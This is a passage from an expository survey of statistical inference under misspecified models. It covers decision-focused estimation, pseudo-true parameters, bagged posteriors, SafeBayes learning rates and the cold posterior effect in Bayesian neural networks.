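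Suppose a hospital orders a drug that spoils overnight. Daily demand follows an exponential distribution with mean one litre. Each leftover litre costs 1 and each missing litre costs 99, so the best order is the amount that covers demand on 99% of days, 4.61 litres. The hospital models demand as normal with unknown mean θ and a standard deviation of 1, under which the best order is θ + 2.33. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood gives θ = 1 and an order of 3.33 litres. Integrated estimation gives θ = 2.28, which is more than twice the true average demand but leads to the right order.

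| Days of records | Average daily cost, estimate-then-optimise | Average daily cost, integrated estimation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.98 | 6.22 |
| 50 | 5.95 | 5.46 |
| Unlimited | 5.92 | 4.61 |

With 30 days of records, integrated estimation does worse than estimate-then-optimise because it amounts to ordering the highest demand seen so far, which varies a lot by chance. Estimate-then-optimise uses the average of all 30 days, which varies much less. By 50 days, the model's error matters more than the chance variation.

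If demand really were normal with a standard deviation of 1, estimate-then-optimise would keep its advantage. In large samples, the variance of the order and the regret, which is the expected cost above that of the best order, would both be about 14 times as large with integrated estimation.

Elmachtoub and colleagues proved that this reversal holds generally for smooth problems. When the model is right, every method's regret shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and estimate-then-optimise does best, followed by integrated estimation and then sample average approximation. This ordering holds for the whole distribution of regret as well as its average. Estimate-then-optimise beats integrated estimation because, with a correct model and a large sample, maximum likelihood attains the Cramér–Rao bound, a limit on the precision of estimates. Integrated estimation beats sample average approximation because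 it considers only actions that are best for some parameter value, which leaves less room for chance variation.

When the model is wrong, the ordering reverses. The regret of sample average approximation still falls to zero, but the regret of integrated estimation and of estimate-then-optimise may approach positive limits. The limit for estimate-then-optimise is at least as high as the limit for integrated estimation, because integrated estimation finds the best action that any parameter value can lead to. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) cites a similar result by Hu and colleagues for linear costs: ordinary squared-error fitting can learn faster when the model is right, so fitting to the decision is mainly useful when the model is wrong.

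The 2023 theorem compares the methods with unlimited data, so taken literally it implies that even the smallest misspecification reverses their ranking. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with bounds for finite samples. Integrated estimation leads to large regrets less often when the model is clearly wrong, but estimate-then-optimise can do better when the model is nearly right.

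In *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025) let the size of the misspecification shrink as n^(−α) while sampling error shrinks as n^(−1/2). This is a mathematical device for comparing the two errors, since real misspecification does not shrink with more data. If α is above 1/2, sampling error dominates and estimate-then-optimise performs best, while if α is below 1/2, misspecification dominates and the ranking reverses. At exactly 1/2, the expected regret is the sum of a variance term and a bias term, which rank the methods in opposite orders, so any of the three can perform best. In simulated stock-control problems, integrated estimation had the lowest regret in this middle case.

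Lan and colleagues also found that some errors in a model are almost harmless. Suppose the model is a normal distribution with an adjustable mean, and the true distribution is a normal one tilted slightly towards higher values, so that it is no longer normal. A small tilt has nearly the same effect as a small shift in the mean. Fitting the model by maximum likelihood produces that shift, and the remaining error in the decision is negligible compared with sampling error.

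Parameters fitted to a decision suit only the costs used to choose them, a drawback these rankings leave out. If a leftover litre and a missing litre each came to cost 1, the best order would be 0.69 litres, at an average cost of 0.69. Using the maximum likelihood value, θ = 1, would cost 0.74. Keeping θ = 2.28 from the earlier fit would cost 1.48, about twice as much.

### When the pseudo-true value is not the quantity of interest

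Sometimes the learner wants to know a quantity that exists whether or not the model is right, such as the average effect of a treatment. In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) ask when a Bayesian should act as if the pseudo-true value were that quantity. They set sampling error aside by assuming that the learner knows the distribution of the data exactly. They study linear models that imply more equations than unknown parameters, so a wrong model usually cannot satisfy all its equations at once. The pseudo-true value minimises a weighted sum of the squared errors in the equations, and the minimum, J_W, measures how badly the model fits.

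Suppose four very large studies estimate the effect of one treatment as 1, 2, 4 and 5. The model assumes that none is biased, which cannot be true. With equal weights, the pseudo-true effect is the average, 3, and J_W is 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10. The true effect could be anything, because all four studies might share a bias. The learner therefore needs a prior for the biases as well as for the effect.

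Andrews and colleagues consider rotation-invariant priors, under which the probability of a set of biases depends on their overall size (the weighted sum of their squares) and not on their direction. Biases of +1, +1, +1 and +1 are as probable as biases of +1, −1, +1 and −1. They prove that, if the biases average zero under the prior and certain other conditions hold, these are the only priors for which the weighted sum of squared errors contains all the information in the data about the effect. Such priors are a natural choice for anyone who fits a model by minimising that sum.

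Within this class, the posterior concentrates on the pseudo-true value if the prior treats the biases as negligible and has thin tails. For example, if the learner believes that the biases are normal with a standard deviation of 0.01 and has a flat prior for the effect, the posterior for the effect is centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 0.005, even though the studies disagree by as much as 4. As the assumed size of the biases goes to zero, the expected-utility decision approaches the plug-in decision at the pseudo-true value, if the loss is bounded and changes smoothly enough.

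A small change to the prior can undo this concentration. Suppose the learner assigns a probability of one in a million to the biases having a standard deviation of 2. The disagreement between the studies is so improbable under the small biases that the larger ones dominate the posterior, and the posterior standard deviation of the effect rises from 0.005 to 1. Andrews and colleagues prove that, unless the model fits perfectly, mixing in any fixed prior that allows biases of every size has this effect as the assumed size of the biases goes to zero, however little weight that prior gets.

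Heavy tails also prevent concentration. If the prior for the biases is a t distribution, which gives extreme values more probability than a normal distribution does, the posterior stays spread out however small the assumed scale. After seeing a large misfit, a learner with a thin-tailed prior concludes that the biases are barely larger than the misfit requires, while one with a heavy-tailed prior concludes that they may be much larger.

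The paper concludes that pseudo-true values are relevant to decisions only in special cases. This is fair when the action depends on the spread of the posterior, as a safety margin does. But if the loss is squared error and the posterior is symmetric around 3, the best guess is 3 however wide the posterior is. In the paper's own example of setting a subsidy, the best action doesn't depend on the posterior's width either.

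They also derive an interval for the true effect. With k equations and p parameters, it is

pseudo-true value ± t · σ · √(J_W / (k − p))

where t is the critical value of a t distribution with k − p degrees of freedom and σ depends on how sharply the fit worsens away from the pseudo-true value. For the four studies, t is 3.18 and σ is 1/2, so the 95% interval is 3 ± 2.9. If the studies had found 2.8, 2.9, 3.1 and 3.2, it would be 3 ± 0.29. This is the usual t-interval for the mean of four numbers, with unknown biases in place of sampling noise.

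A more familiar method assumes an upper limit, d, on the overall size of the biases and reports every effect consistent with that limit. For the four studies, the result is 3 ± ½√(d² − J_W). If d² is 12, the interval is 3 ± 1.7 when the studies nearly agree but only 3 ± 0.7 when they disagree sharply. The interval narrows as the fit gets worse because the disagreement accounts for most of the permitted bias, leaving little for an error the studies share. The interval from Andrews and colleagues widens instead, and it requires no limit on the biases.

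The 95% coverage of their interval is an average over the prior, calculated before the learner sees the data, so it does not guarantee a 95% chance of being right for any particular set of results. The coverage also depends heavily on rotation invariance. If all four studies used the same flawed questionnaire, they could agree closely and still be wrong by 2. A learner who suspects a shared flaw does not have a rotation-invariant prior, and a narrow interval should not reassure them.

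### Checking and expanding the model

In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2011) object to treating a wrong model as fixed. Bayes' rule only moves probability between the values already in the model, so it cannot show that all of them fit badly. Adding a "none of the above" hypothesis does not solve the problem, because the learner would have to calculate how probable the data are under it. Gelman and Shalizi argue that statisticians should check the model against the data and change it when it fails in a way that matters.

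Their main tool is the posterior predictive check. The statistician draws parameters from the posterior, simulates a data set the same size as the real one, and repeats this many times. If an important feature of the real data is rare in the simulations, the model does not account for that feature.

Gelman and Shalizi describe a study of American elections by Gelman and other colleagues, who first fitted a model in which some states were more Republican than others but income had the same effect on voting everywhere. Graphs of the survey data against the fitted curves showed that this was wrong, so they let the effect of income vary by state. The new model showed a much larger gap in voting between rich and poor people in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich states such as Connecticut. That model also failed after the 2008 election, so they expanded it to allow for curved relationships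 between income and voting.

The same approach can repair the payoff-curve example. The fitted line is too high at both ends and too low in the middle, so a plot of the errors would suggest adding an x² term. With that term, the model is correct, and with enough data all three decision rules lead to a setting close to 2/3.

The learner first has to notice the pattern. A standard test for curvature at the 5% level would detect it about 23% of the time with 30 observations, 61% with 100, and almost always with 1,000. With 100 observations, a learner who samples from the posterior of the straight-line model already chooses x = 1 about 99.8% of the time, but the test still misses the curve about 39% of the time. If the learner had tried only settings below 0.2, detecting the curve as reliably would take 625 times as many observations.

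Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge that passing a check means little unless the check was likely to expose the error, and that statisticians disagree about whether posterior predictive checks are powerful enough. Failing a check is not decisive either, because every model in social science will fail one given enough data. They recommend designing checks to find the errors that would undermine a particular conclusion. For the payoff curve, this means testing for a bend near the recommended setting instead of measuring the overall fit.

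Some errors cannot be detected from the data. A bias shared by all four studies would produce the same results as a different treatment effect with no shared bias. Checking the model more carefully cannot distinguish the two possibilities, but a fifth study with a different questionnaire might.

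## Posterior peaks that are unstable or misplaced

The posterior of a wrong model settles on the pseudo-true parameter only if one value is clearly closest to the truth and the posterior moves towards it. When two values are about equally close to the truth, which one gets nearly all the probability depends on chance. In a model with many parameters, the posterior can also move away from the closest value for a long time as data accumulate.

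### Two equally wrong models

Suppose a coin is fair, but the model allows only a 40% or a 60% chance of heads. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) uses this example to show how a posterior behaves when the options are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The log odds therefore follow a random walk, moving up or down by 0.405 with equal probability on each toss. Their average stays at zero, but their standard deviation after n tosses is 0.405√n, or about 13 after 1,000 tosses.

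The posterior probability assigned to 60% is between 1% and 99% only when the log-odds are within 4.6 of zero. This range stays fixed as the walk of the log-odds spreads out, so moderate posterior probabilities become rare.

| Tosses | Data sets that leave both values above 1% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% |

The tosses contain no evidence for either value over the other. Yet after a million tosses, a learner will almost always be nearly certain of one value, which will be 40% half the time and 60% the other half.

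The same thing happens when the learner compares two whole models, each with its own parameters. Let μ be the average amount by which one observation raises the log-likelihood of the first model above that of the second, and let σ be the standard deviation of that amount. After n observations the difference in log-likelihood has mean nμ and standard deviation √n·σ. The ratio of the two,

η = √n · μ / σ

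is the standardised advantage of the first model. The difference is approximately normal, so it is positive with probability Φ(η), where Φ(η) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below η.

Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, turn this into a theorem. In large samples, the posterior probability of the first model approaches a Bernoulli(Φ(η)) variable, which equals 1 with probability Φ(η) and 0 otherwise. If η is 1, about 16% of data sets lead to near certainty in the worse model, and if η is 2, about 2% do. The theorem assumes that μ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so η stays fixed as the sample grows. In practice μ is usually fixed, so η grows with the sample and the posterior eventually concentrates on the better model. The theorem describes the period before then. Huggins and Miller prove it for models with a single parameter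 value each and, when η is zero, for models with free parameters.

That period can be long. Yang and Zhu change the first option from 40% to 42%. The coin is fair, so 42% is slightly better than the other option, 60%. After 1,000 tosses, the posterior still gives the worse value a probability above 99% in 14.8% of data sets. This happens in more than 1% of data sets at every sample size from 36 to 11,611. At about 2,400 tosses, when the standardised advantage reaches 1, the worse value is ahead in 16% of data sets and has a posterior probability above 99% in about 11%.

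Such errors would be much rarer if one of the options were true. The ratio of a false value's likelihood to the true value's likelihood averages exactly 1 over data generated from the true value. Because this ratio is never negative, it can reach 99 with probability at most 1/99. With equal prior probabilities, a false value can therefore reach 99% posterior probability in at most about 1% of data sets, whatever the sample size. This bound is no longer guaranteed when every option is false.

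The problem arises when the options are nearly tied but make very different predictions, so its severity depends on σ as well as μ. If the options are 40% and 42%, then 42% has the same average advantage as it had over 60%, because 40% and 60% are equally far from the truth. But 40% and 42% are wrong in the same direction and lead to similar predictions, so σ is about one-ninth as large. After 1,000 tosses, η is 5.7, and 42% almost always wins.

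Yang and Zhu also describe ties that are less troublesome. Suppose a balance has no bias, and one model assumes that its bias is negative while the other assumes that it is positive. As data accumulate, the bias estimated under each model approaches zero, but the posterior probability of each model does not converge and still varies from one data set to another. If the assumed noise is right, this probability is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The choice of model has little effect on most decisions, since both give almost the same predictions.

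### Evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu studied the problem because biologists kept getting suspiciously confident answers about how species are related. The first Bayesian analysis of an evolutionary tree, in 1996, gave one tree for five species of great apes a posterior probability of 0.9999 from only 739 sites in the genetic sequence. Later researchers sometimes found strong support for conflicting trees when they analysed the same data under different models of how DNA changes.

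Four species can be joined into three different trees, depending on which species pair up. Yang and Zhu simulated DNA from one of these trees, with a very short branch between the two pairs and with some sites changing faster than others. They analysed the sequences with a model in which all sites change at the same rate. The model was therefore wrong whichever tree it used, though slightly less wrong with the true tree than with the other two.

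| Sites in the sequence | True tree gets less than 1% | A wrong tree gets more than 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% of data sets | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |

Ten times as much data made the errors more common. With unlimited data, the posterior favors the true tree, but Yang and Zhu found that strong support for wrong trees was too frequent over a range wider than 1,000 to 100,000 sites.

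In the coin example, adding the true model, 50%, as a third option solves the problem, so one could blame the user for leaving it out. The equivalent for trees is to give some prior probability to a "star" tree, in which all the species split at once. Yang and Zhu object that such trees may be biologically implausible and that the posterior becomes extremely sensitive to the prior. They also point out that biologists have spent three decades building more elaborate models of DNA change. Extreme sensitivity to the remaining errors is a weakness in a method of inference, even if the method follows correctly from its assumptions.

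### Averaging over resampled data

Huggins and Miller propose replacing the posterior with the bagged posterior, or BayesBag. The learner draws M observations at random with replacement from a data set of N observations, so some can appear several times and others not at all. The learner computes the posterior for this resampled data set, repeats the process many times, and averages the posteriors. Biologists had suggested the idea for evolutionary trees in 2002.

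Averaging over resampled copies of the data works because the copies imitate the chance variation between real data sets. If each copy is as large as the original and the observed log-odds are W standard deviations above zero, the copies' log-odds scatter around W with a standard deviation of about 1 in the same units. Nearly every copy gives one model a probability close to 1, so the first model's average probability is roughly the share of copies that favour it, which is Φ(W). If the models are equally wrong, W is a standard normal variable and Φ(W) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

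Smaller copies bring the result closer to an even split. If M is a fraction c of N, the mean of the log-odds in the copies is multiplied by c, but their standard deviation is multiplied only by √c, so the bagged probability is about Φ(√c·W). If c goes to zero while M grows faster than √N, the bagged probability of each of two equally wrong models approaches 1/2 for any nonzero prior probabilities.

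Bagging makes both confident mistakes and confident correct answers less common. With η = 1 and full-sized copies, bagging gives the better model a probability below 10% in about 1% of data sets, whereas the ordinary posterior gives it a probability near 0 in 16%. Bagging gives the better model a probability above 90% in about 39% of data sets, while the ordinary posterior gives it a probability near 1 in 84%.

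Huggins and Miller found in simulations that bagging also moves probabilities away from 0 and 1 when one of the models is right. The shift was slight if the copies were nearly as large as the data, and much larger if they were small. They suggest a copy size of M = N^0.95 by default, and M = N^0.75 when the models are clearly wrong and data are plentiful. For 10,000 observations, these sizes are about 6,300 and 1,000.

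The method also requires more computation. Huggins and Miller found that about 100 copies are enough, so the learner must compute about 100 posteriors instead of one, though separate computers can work on them at the same time.

They tested the method on mitochondrial DNA from 13 whale species and a hippopotamus, using five models of molecular change. For each model, they found the set of most probable trees that together held 99% of the posterior. Under ordinary Bayesian inference, the set for the simplest model shared at most 0.2% of its probability with the set for any other model. With bagging, the sets for every pair of models overlapped, typically by 30% to 50%. Spreading the probability over a huge number of trees would also create overlap, so they checked for this and found that the bagged sets for the DNA models all contained the two trees that the most flexible DNA model had favoured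 under ordinary inference.

Bagging can also correct the width of a posterior for a continuous parameter. In *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors*, Huggins and Miller (2023) give an example where the model assumes that observations have a standard deviation of 1, but the true value is 5. They simulated six data sets of 100 observations. Without bagging, the 95% credible set missed the true mean in five of them, and many pairs of posteriors barely overlapped.

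They propose a reproducibility test that does not require defining the true parameter. Two valid 95% sets computed from independent data sets both contain the quantity of interest at least 90.25% (0.95²) of the time, so they must overlap at least that often. By their formula, the ordinary credible sets in this example would overlap only 42% of the time, and the bagged ones more than 99%.

The variance of the bagged posterior is the average variance of the posteriors for the copies plus the variance of their means. In the example, these are about 1/n and 25/n, for a total of 26/n. The true variance of the sample mean is 25/n, so the bagged posterior is only slightly too wide. If the model were right, each part would be 1/n and the bagged posterior would be about 41% wider than necessary. Copies twice as large as the data would correct this. For parameters, Huggins and Miller therefore recommend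 M = N if the model is wrong and M = 2N if it is right. They recommend smaller copies for choosing between models.

### A posterior that favours ever larger models

In the coin example, the posterior is at least as likely to favor the better option as the worse one. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, by Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen, describes a more systematic failure. In their simplest experiment, they generate each data point by tossing a fair coin. If it lands heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is normal noise with mean zero and variance 1/20. If it lands tails, the point is exactly (0, 0).

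The learner fits polynomials of degree 0 to 50 and assumes that the noise has the same variance at every x. The best choice in this model is the simplest, a flat line at y = 0 with a noise variance of 1/40, the average of 0 and 1/20. This line gives the correct average of y for every x, so only the assumption of constant noise is wrong. The data contain no outliers. Half the points lie exactly on the line, which ought to make the problem easier.

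With 100 points, the average curve under the posterior still swings well away from zero. When Grünwald and van Ommen trained the same learner only on the points with noise, it did very well despite having half as much data. The points at (0, 0) cause the failure because they make the noise uneven.

The main experiments replaced the polynomial with up to 50 or 100 separate inputs, of which only four matter. As the sample grew, the posterior at first favoured models with more and more useless inputs. Over the first 100 observations, its average squared error was about three times that of the best parameters. It eventually recovered, but more slowly with 100 available inputs than with 50. When the noise was correctly specified, ordinary Bayesian inference did very well and the extra inputs did no harm.

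Grünwald and van Ommen infer that the posterior might never recover if the number of inputs is unlimited. They do not prove this for regression, but Grünwald and John Langford proved in 2007 that it can happen in a more artificial classification problem. The convergence theorems for wrong models do not rule it out, because they require stronger conditions than the corresponding theorems for correct models.

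### Why the mixture can beat all its members

A model's posterior probability depends on the probability it assigns to the whole data set. This is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each observation given the earlier ones. Each of those is an average over all the model's parameter values, weighted by their posterior at that point. A model therefore gains probability when this average predicts well, even if no single parameter value does.

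A mixture can be more accurate than any of its members. If the two coin options, 40% and 60%, are equally probable, their average is 50%, which is exactly right although both options are wrong. Grünwald calls the extreme case hypercompression, where the mixture predicts the data substantially better, by log score, than even the best single parameter value.

In the regression problem, hypercompression works by mixing curves that each have constant noise variance to imitate noise whose variance changes with x. Suppose the posterior contains many complicated curves with a noise variance of 1/160, a quarter of the best constant value. All the curves pass through (0, 0). Everywhere else, their values have a variance of 3/160 and their average is off by 0.1. The mixture then has a variance of 1/160 at x = 0 and 1/160 + 3/160 = 1/40 elsewhere.

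The log loss of a prediction is the negative logarithm of the density it assigns to the outcome, so lower is better. The loss can be negative because a density can exceed 1.

| Prediction | Log loss at (0, 0) | Log loss elsewhere | Average log loss | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line, best constant noise | −0.93 | 0.07 | −0.43 | 0.025 |
| Mixture of complicated curves | −1.62 | 0.27 | −0.67 | 0.030 |
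| One curve drawn from the mixture | −1.62 | 4.68 | 1.53 | 0.039 |

The mixture predicts so well at (0, 0) that its gain there outweighs its errors elsewhere, and its average log loss is 0.25 lower than the flat line's. Over 100 observations, a difference of this size would multiply the odds in favour of the complicated curves by more than ten billion. Yet the mixture's squared error is 20% higher than the flat line's, and a single curve's is 58% higher.

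In a model of fixed size, the remaining curves become more alike as data accumulate, so their mixture can no longer reproduce uneven noise and the posterior recovers. Curves in a larger model can still differ, which is why the posterior can keep moving to larger models. The failure cannot occur if the model is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its distributions. A regression model with normal noise is not convex, and making it convex would require allowing noise of almost any shape.

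Hypercompression is also a warning sign. If the model and prior are right, the mixture's total log loss will be K or more units below that of the data-generating parameter value with probability at most e^(−K). In one of Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, the mixture's loss was more than 30 units below that of the best parameter value after about 90 observations. If that value had generated the data, the probability of such a large gap would have been less than one in ten trillion.

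A learner who only wants the lowest log loss should keep the ordinary posterior, since the mixture already has low log loss. The learner needs a repair when the decision depends on the average of y or when the task calls for one good curve.

### Giving the data less weight

The repair that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is a generalised posterior. It raises the likelihood to a power ω, the learning rate, before combining it with the prior:

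p(θ | y, ω) ∝ p(θ) · p(y | θ)^ω

A rate of 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a rate of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. At a rate ω between 0 and 1, the learner treats n observations roughly as though there were ωn of them. Some researchers use a rate above 1 with neural networks, which sharpens the posterior.

For linear regression with a fixed set of inputs, a rate of ω gives the same average coefficients as ordinary inference with the prior variance multiplied by ω. A lower rate therefore pulls the coefficients more strongly towards zero, which flattens the complicated curves.

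The right rate depends on how the model is wrong, so the learner has to choose it from the data. The obvious approach is to pick the rate at which the mixture has predicted best so far. This fails because it rewards hypercompression, and it tends to choose a rate close to 1. SafeBayes, an algorithm that Grünwald introduced in 2012, judges the individual members of the posterior instead:

1. Take a list of candidate rates. The main experiments used 25 values from 1 down to 1/256.
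2. For each rate, go through the observations in order and compute the generalised posterior from the earlier observations only.
3. Calculate the log loss of each parameter value on the new observation, and average these losses over the posterior.
4. Add up the averages and choose the rate with the lowest total.

In the table above, step 3 would give the complicated curves a loss of 1.53 per observation instead of −0.67. The flat line would have a loss of −0.43, so SafeBayes would favour a learning rate that brought the posterior closer to that line. In expectation, a loss averaged over individual members can never be lower than the best member's loss, so the method rules out hypercompression.

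In the polynomial example with 100 points, SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4 and produced a curve close to the flat line. In the main experiments, it needed about twice as many observations to reach the accuracy it had with a correct model, which is as good as one could expect when half the points carry almost no information. With a correct model, it usually did slightly worse than ordinary inference.

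The theoretical support is weaker than these results. Grünwald proved that SafeBayes finds the best distribution in the model, assuming that the ratio between any two of the model's densities is bounded and that the learner averages the posteriors from all earlier stages. Linear regression with normal noise does not meet the first condition, and Grünwald and van Ommen mostly left out the averaging. They describe their data as "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data cause the same failure. In the *Supplementary material* to the 2017 version, they also acknowledge that wrong models cause some problems that neither SafeBayes nor the generalised posterior can solve.

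### Other ways to choose the learning rate

SafeBayes aims for good predictions, but a learner may care more about whether a 95% credible set really has 95% coverage. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, judged four methods mainly by coverage. Besides SafeBayes, they tested:

- a method by Holmes and Walker, which matches the information the learner expects to gain from an observation to what it would be if the model were right;
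- a method by Lyddon and colleagues, which matches the spread of the posterior to that of estimates from randomly reweighted data;
- generalised posterior calibration, by Syring and Martin, which adjusts the rate until 95% of the credible sets from resampled data contain the original estimate.

The simplest test was a normal model with the wrong variance. If the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one, a rate of 1/4 gives the posterior the right width. All four methods did well when the error was small. As it grew, the coverage of SafeBayes and of Holmes and Walker's method fell far below 95%, while that of the other two stayed near 95%.

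Wu and Martin then tried linear regression with noise that depended on one input. In the most extreme case, the standard deviation of the noise was 0.01 for the lowest 5% of that input, 0.1 for the middle 90%, and 1 for the highest 5%. Only generalised posterior calibration kept its coverage near 95% in the severe cases. When the noise was only heavy-tailed or lopsided, the choice of method made little difference.

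A third problem was to estimate the smallest improvement in a medical measurement that patients notice, using a logistic regression with the wrong curve. No method worked when the misspecification was severe, because a learning rate mainly changes the width of the posterior, and here the centre was also wrong. When the misspecification was mild, coverage got worse as the sample grew, because the posterior narrowed around the wrong value.

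Wu and Martin got better results when they removed the logistic curve and replaced the log-likelihood with a loss that counts how often a proposed threshold misclassifies a patient. This produces a Gibbs posterior, which is built on a loss function instead of a model of the data. Its credible sets reached 95% coverage with generalised posterior calibration but were still too narrow with SafeBayes. This approach is related to fitting parameters to a decision, since the learner has to specify which errors matter before looking for the best value.

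Whichever method sets the rate, the learner can still average utilities over the wider posterior and choose one action. McAlinn and Takanashi's distinction between beliefs and recipes implies that the extra width is not in itself a reason to act on a random draw.

### How the repairs affect a decision

Acting on a random draw does not protect the learner from a faulty posterior. If the posterior puts 99.9% of its probability on the wrong tree, 99.9% of the draws will be that tree. In the regression example, averaging over the complicated curves gives a squared error of 0.030, and acting on one of them gives 0.039. The learner can reduce the error to 0.025 only if the posterior moves back to the flat line.

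Repairing the posterior may still help only learners who average over it. In the earlier example, the coin is fair, but the model allows only 40% or 60% heads. After 1,000 tosses, the learner can bet 1 at even odds on either side, for a fee of 0.05, or decline. Every bet loses 0.05 on average, so declining is best. But a learner who is sure that the chance of heads is 60% expects to gain 0.15 by betting on heads.

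The expected-utility decision is to decline if the posterior probability of 60% lies between 37.5% and 62.5%.

| Posterior after 1,000 tosses | Data sets in which an averaging learner declines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.5% |
| Bagged, copies of 1,000 | about 27% |
| Bagged, copies of 178 (N^0.75) | about 57% |

With a million tosses and copies of N^0.75, the last figure would rise to about 93%, while the first would fall below 0.1%. Learners who act on the mode or on a single draw get no benefit. They always bet, even when the posterior is perfectly balanced, because declining is not the best action for either 40% or 60%.

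A lower learning rate has a similar effect here. It multiplies the log-odds by ω but does not change which option is ahead. If 516 of the 1,000 tosses are heads, the ordinary posterior favours 60% by about 430,000 to 1, and an averaging learner would decline only if the rate were below about 0.04. With equal prior probabilities, the mode is 60% at any positive rate.

Bagging and a lower learning rate don't add anything to the model. In the earlier payoff-curve example, both would widen the range of slopes, but a learner who fits only straight lines would still miss the best setting.

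## Tests on neural networks: most probable weights and most probable outputs

A neural network involves two probability distributions, each with a mode, or most probable value. The posterior over the weights describes which weights are plausible given the training data. A network with fixed weights also computes a distribution over outputs, such as the possible translations of a sentence. For both distributions, researchers have compared using the mode with averaging and sampling, and none of the three is best in every test.

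### Sharpening the posterior over weights

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, studied a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes and another that judges whether a film review is positive. They drew weights from each posterior with a random walk and averaged the predictions of the resulting networks, 27 for the photographs and 7 for the reviews. They also drew weights from sharpened posteriors, proportional to

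p(θ | y)^(1/T)

where T is the temperature. A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and as T approaches zero only the mode remains. Setting T to 1/10 amounts to counting every observation ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power. (The generalised posterior raises only the likelihood to a power.)

At T = 1, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained as usual by gradient descent. For the photographs, the averaged predictions improved greatly once T fell below 1/10, and they were still better than the single network's at T = 1/10,000. For the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. This improvement at temperatures below 1 is called the cold posterior effect. Wenzel and colleagues found that earlier researchers had often used low temperatures, in one case because of a programming mistake. They knew of no published Bayesian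 network that performed well at T = 1.

The best predictors in these experiments were still averages over several networks, so the results count against the ordinary posterior but don't favour the mode over averaging in general.

Sharpening is the opposite of the repair that Grünwald and van Ommen proposed, which gives the data less weight. Both can be right, because the data can be more or less informative than the likelihood implies. Sharpening helps when they are more informative. In the earlier normal model, the correct learning rate is below 1 if the true standard deviation exceeds the assumed one, and 4 if it is half the assumed one.

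### Rival explanations

One possible cause is faulty sampling. The random walk estimates each step from a small batch of data, so its draws may not come from the posterior. Wenzel and colleagues checked this on small networks with artificial data generated from the model and prior, for which T = 1 must be best on average. Their method and a slower, more exact one both gave the best predictions at T = 1. On the real tasks, the effect remained at every batch size they tried.

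They concluded that sampling was accurate enough, but some doubt remains. *From Global to Local* (2025) notes that the theorems guaranteeing that this kind of sampler works often require conditions that neural networks violate, because many changes to their weights leave the fit unchanged. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that sampling from posteriors with millions of dimensions is feasible, but warns that a sampler can appear to have settled long before it has explored the posterior.

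The prior is another possible cause. Wenzel and colleagues gave every weight an independent standard normal prior. When they drew networks from this prior, each one put nearly all the photographs into just a few classes, which few people would expect of an image classifier before seeing data. Changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect, so a better prior would need a different form. In a separate test, larger networks needed lower temperatures.

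The likelihood may also undercount the evidence. Suppose three people label each photograph and the dataset's compilers keep only the photographs on which all three agree. If the labellers decide independently, the probability that all three choose label y for photograph x is p(y | x, θ)³. A learner who uses p(y | x, θ) counts three labels as one, and sharpening the likelihood corrects this. The literature cited by *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) includes this curation explanation and another based on underfitting.

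Data augmentation raises a similar problem. Engineers often train on flipped and shifted copies of each photograph, and it is unclear how many observations a photograph and its copies should count as. One study in Wenzel and colleagues' survey counted each photograph five times for this reason, which corresponds to T = 1/5. But augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in the review network, which never used augmentation or similar techniques. It also remained when Wenzel and colleagues removed these techniques from the image network, although they called that test slightly inconclusive.

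Researchers still disagree about the cause. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, attribute much of the effect to data augmentation and the choice of likelihood rather than to a flaw in the posterior as a target. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that the effect depends on the network's architecture and that augmentation does not account for every case. *Priors Matter* (2025) also found the effect in reinforcement learning, where agents playing simplified Atari games scored higher at lower temperatures. That paper also cites a proof that, under certain conditions, temperature does not affect predictions when data are plentiful. One would expect this if the posterior is already narrow.

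### Posterior averages on unfamiliar inputs

Averaging can also fail when new inputs differ from the training data. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) discuss an image classifier whose posterior average was over five percentage points more accurate than the mode on ordinary test photographs. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average was right 44% of the time and the mode 69%. (In these experiments, "the mode" is a network that gradient descent found by maximising the posterior density, so it may be only a local peak.)

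Their explanation starts with handwritten digits. In a standard set of digit images, the pixels in the corners are always black, with a brightness of zero. A network multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight w, so a corner pixel's weight never affects the predictions on the training data. The likelihood is then the same for every value of w. If the prior for w is independent of the other weights, Bayes' rule gives

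p(w | data) = p(w)

A draw from the posterior therefore has random weights on the corner pixels. These weights are zero at the mode, because a normal prior centred on zero is highest there. The corners then have no effect on the network's output, even when they are no longer black.

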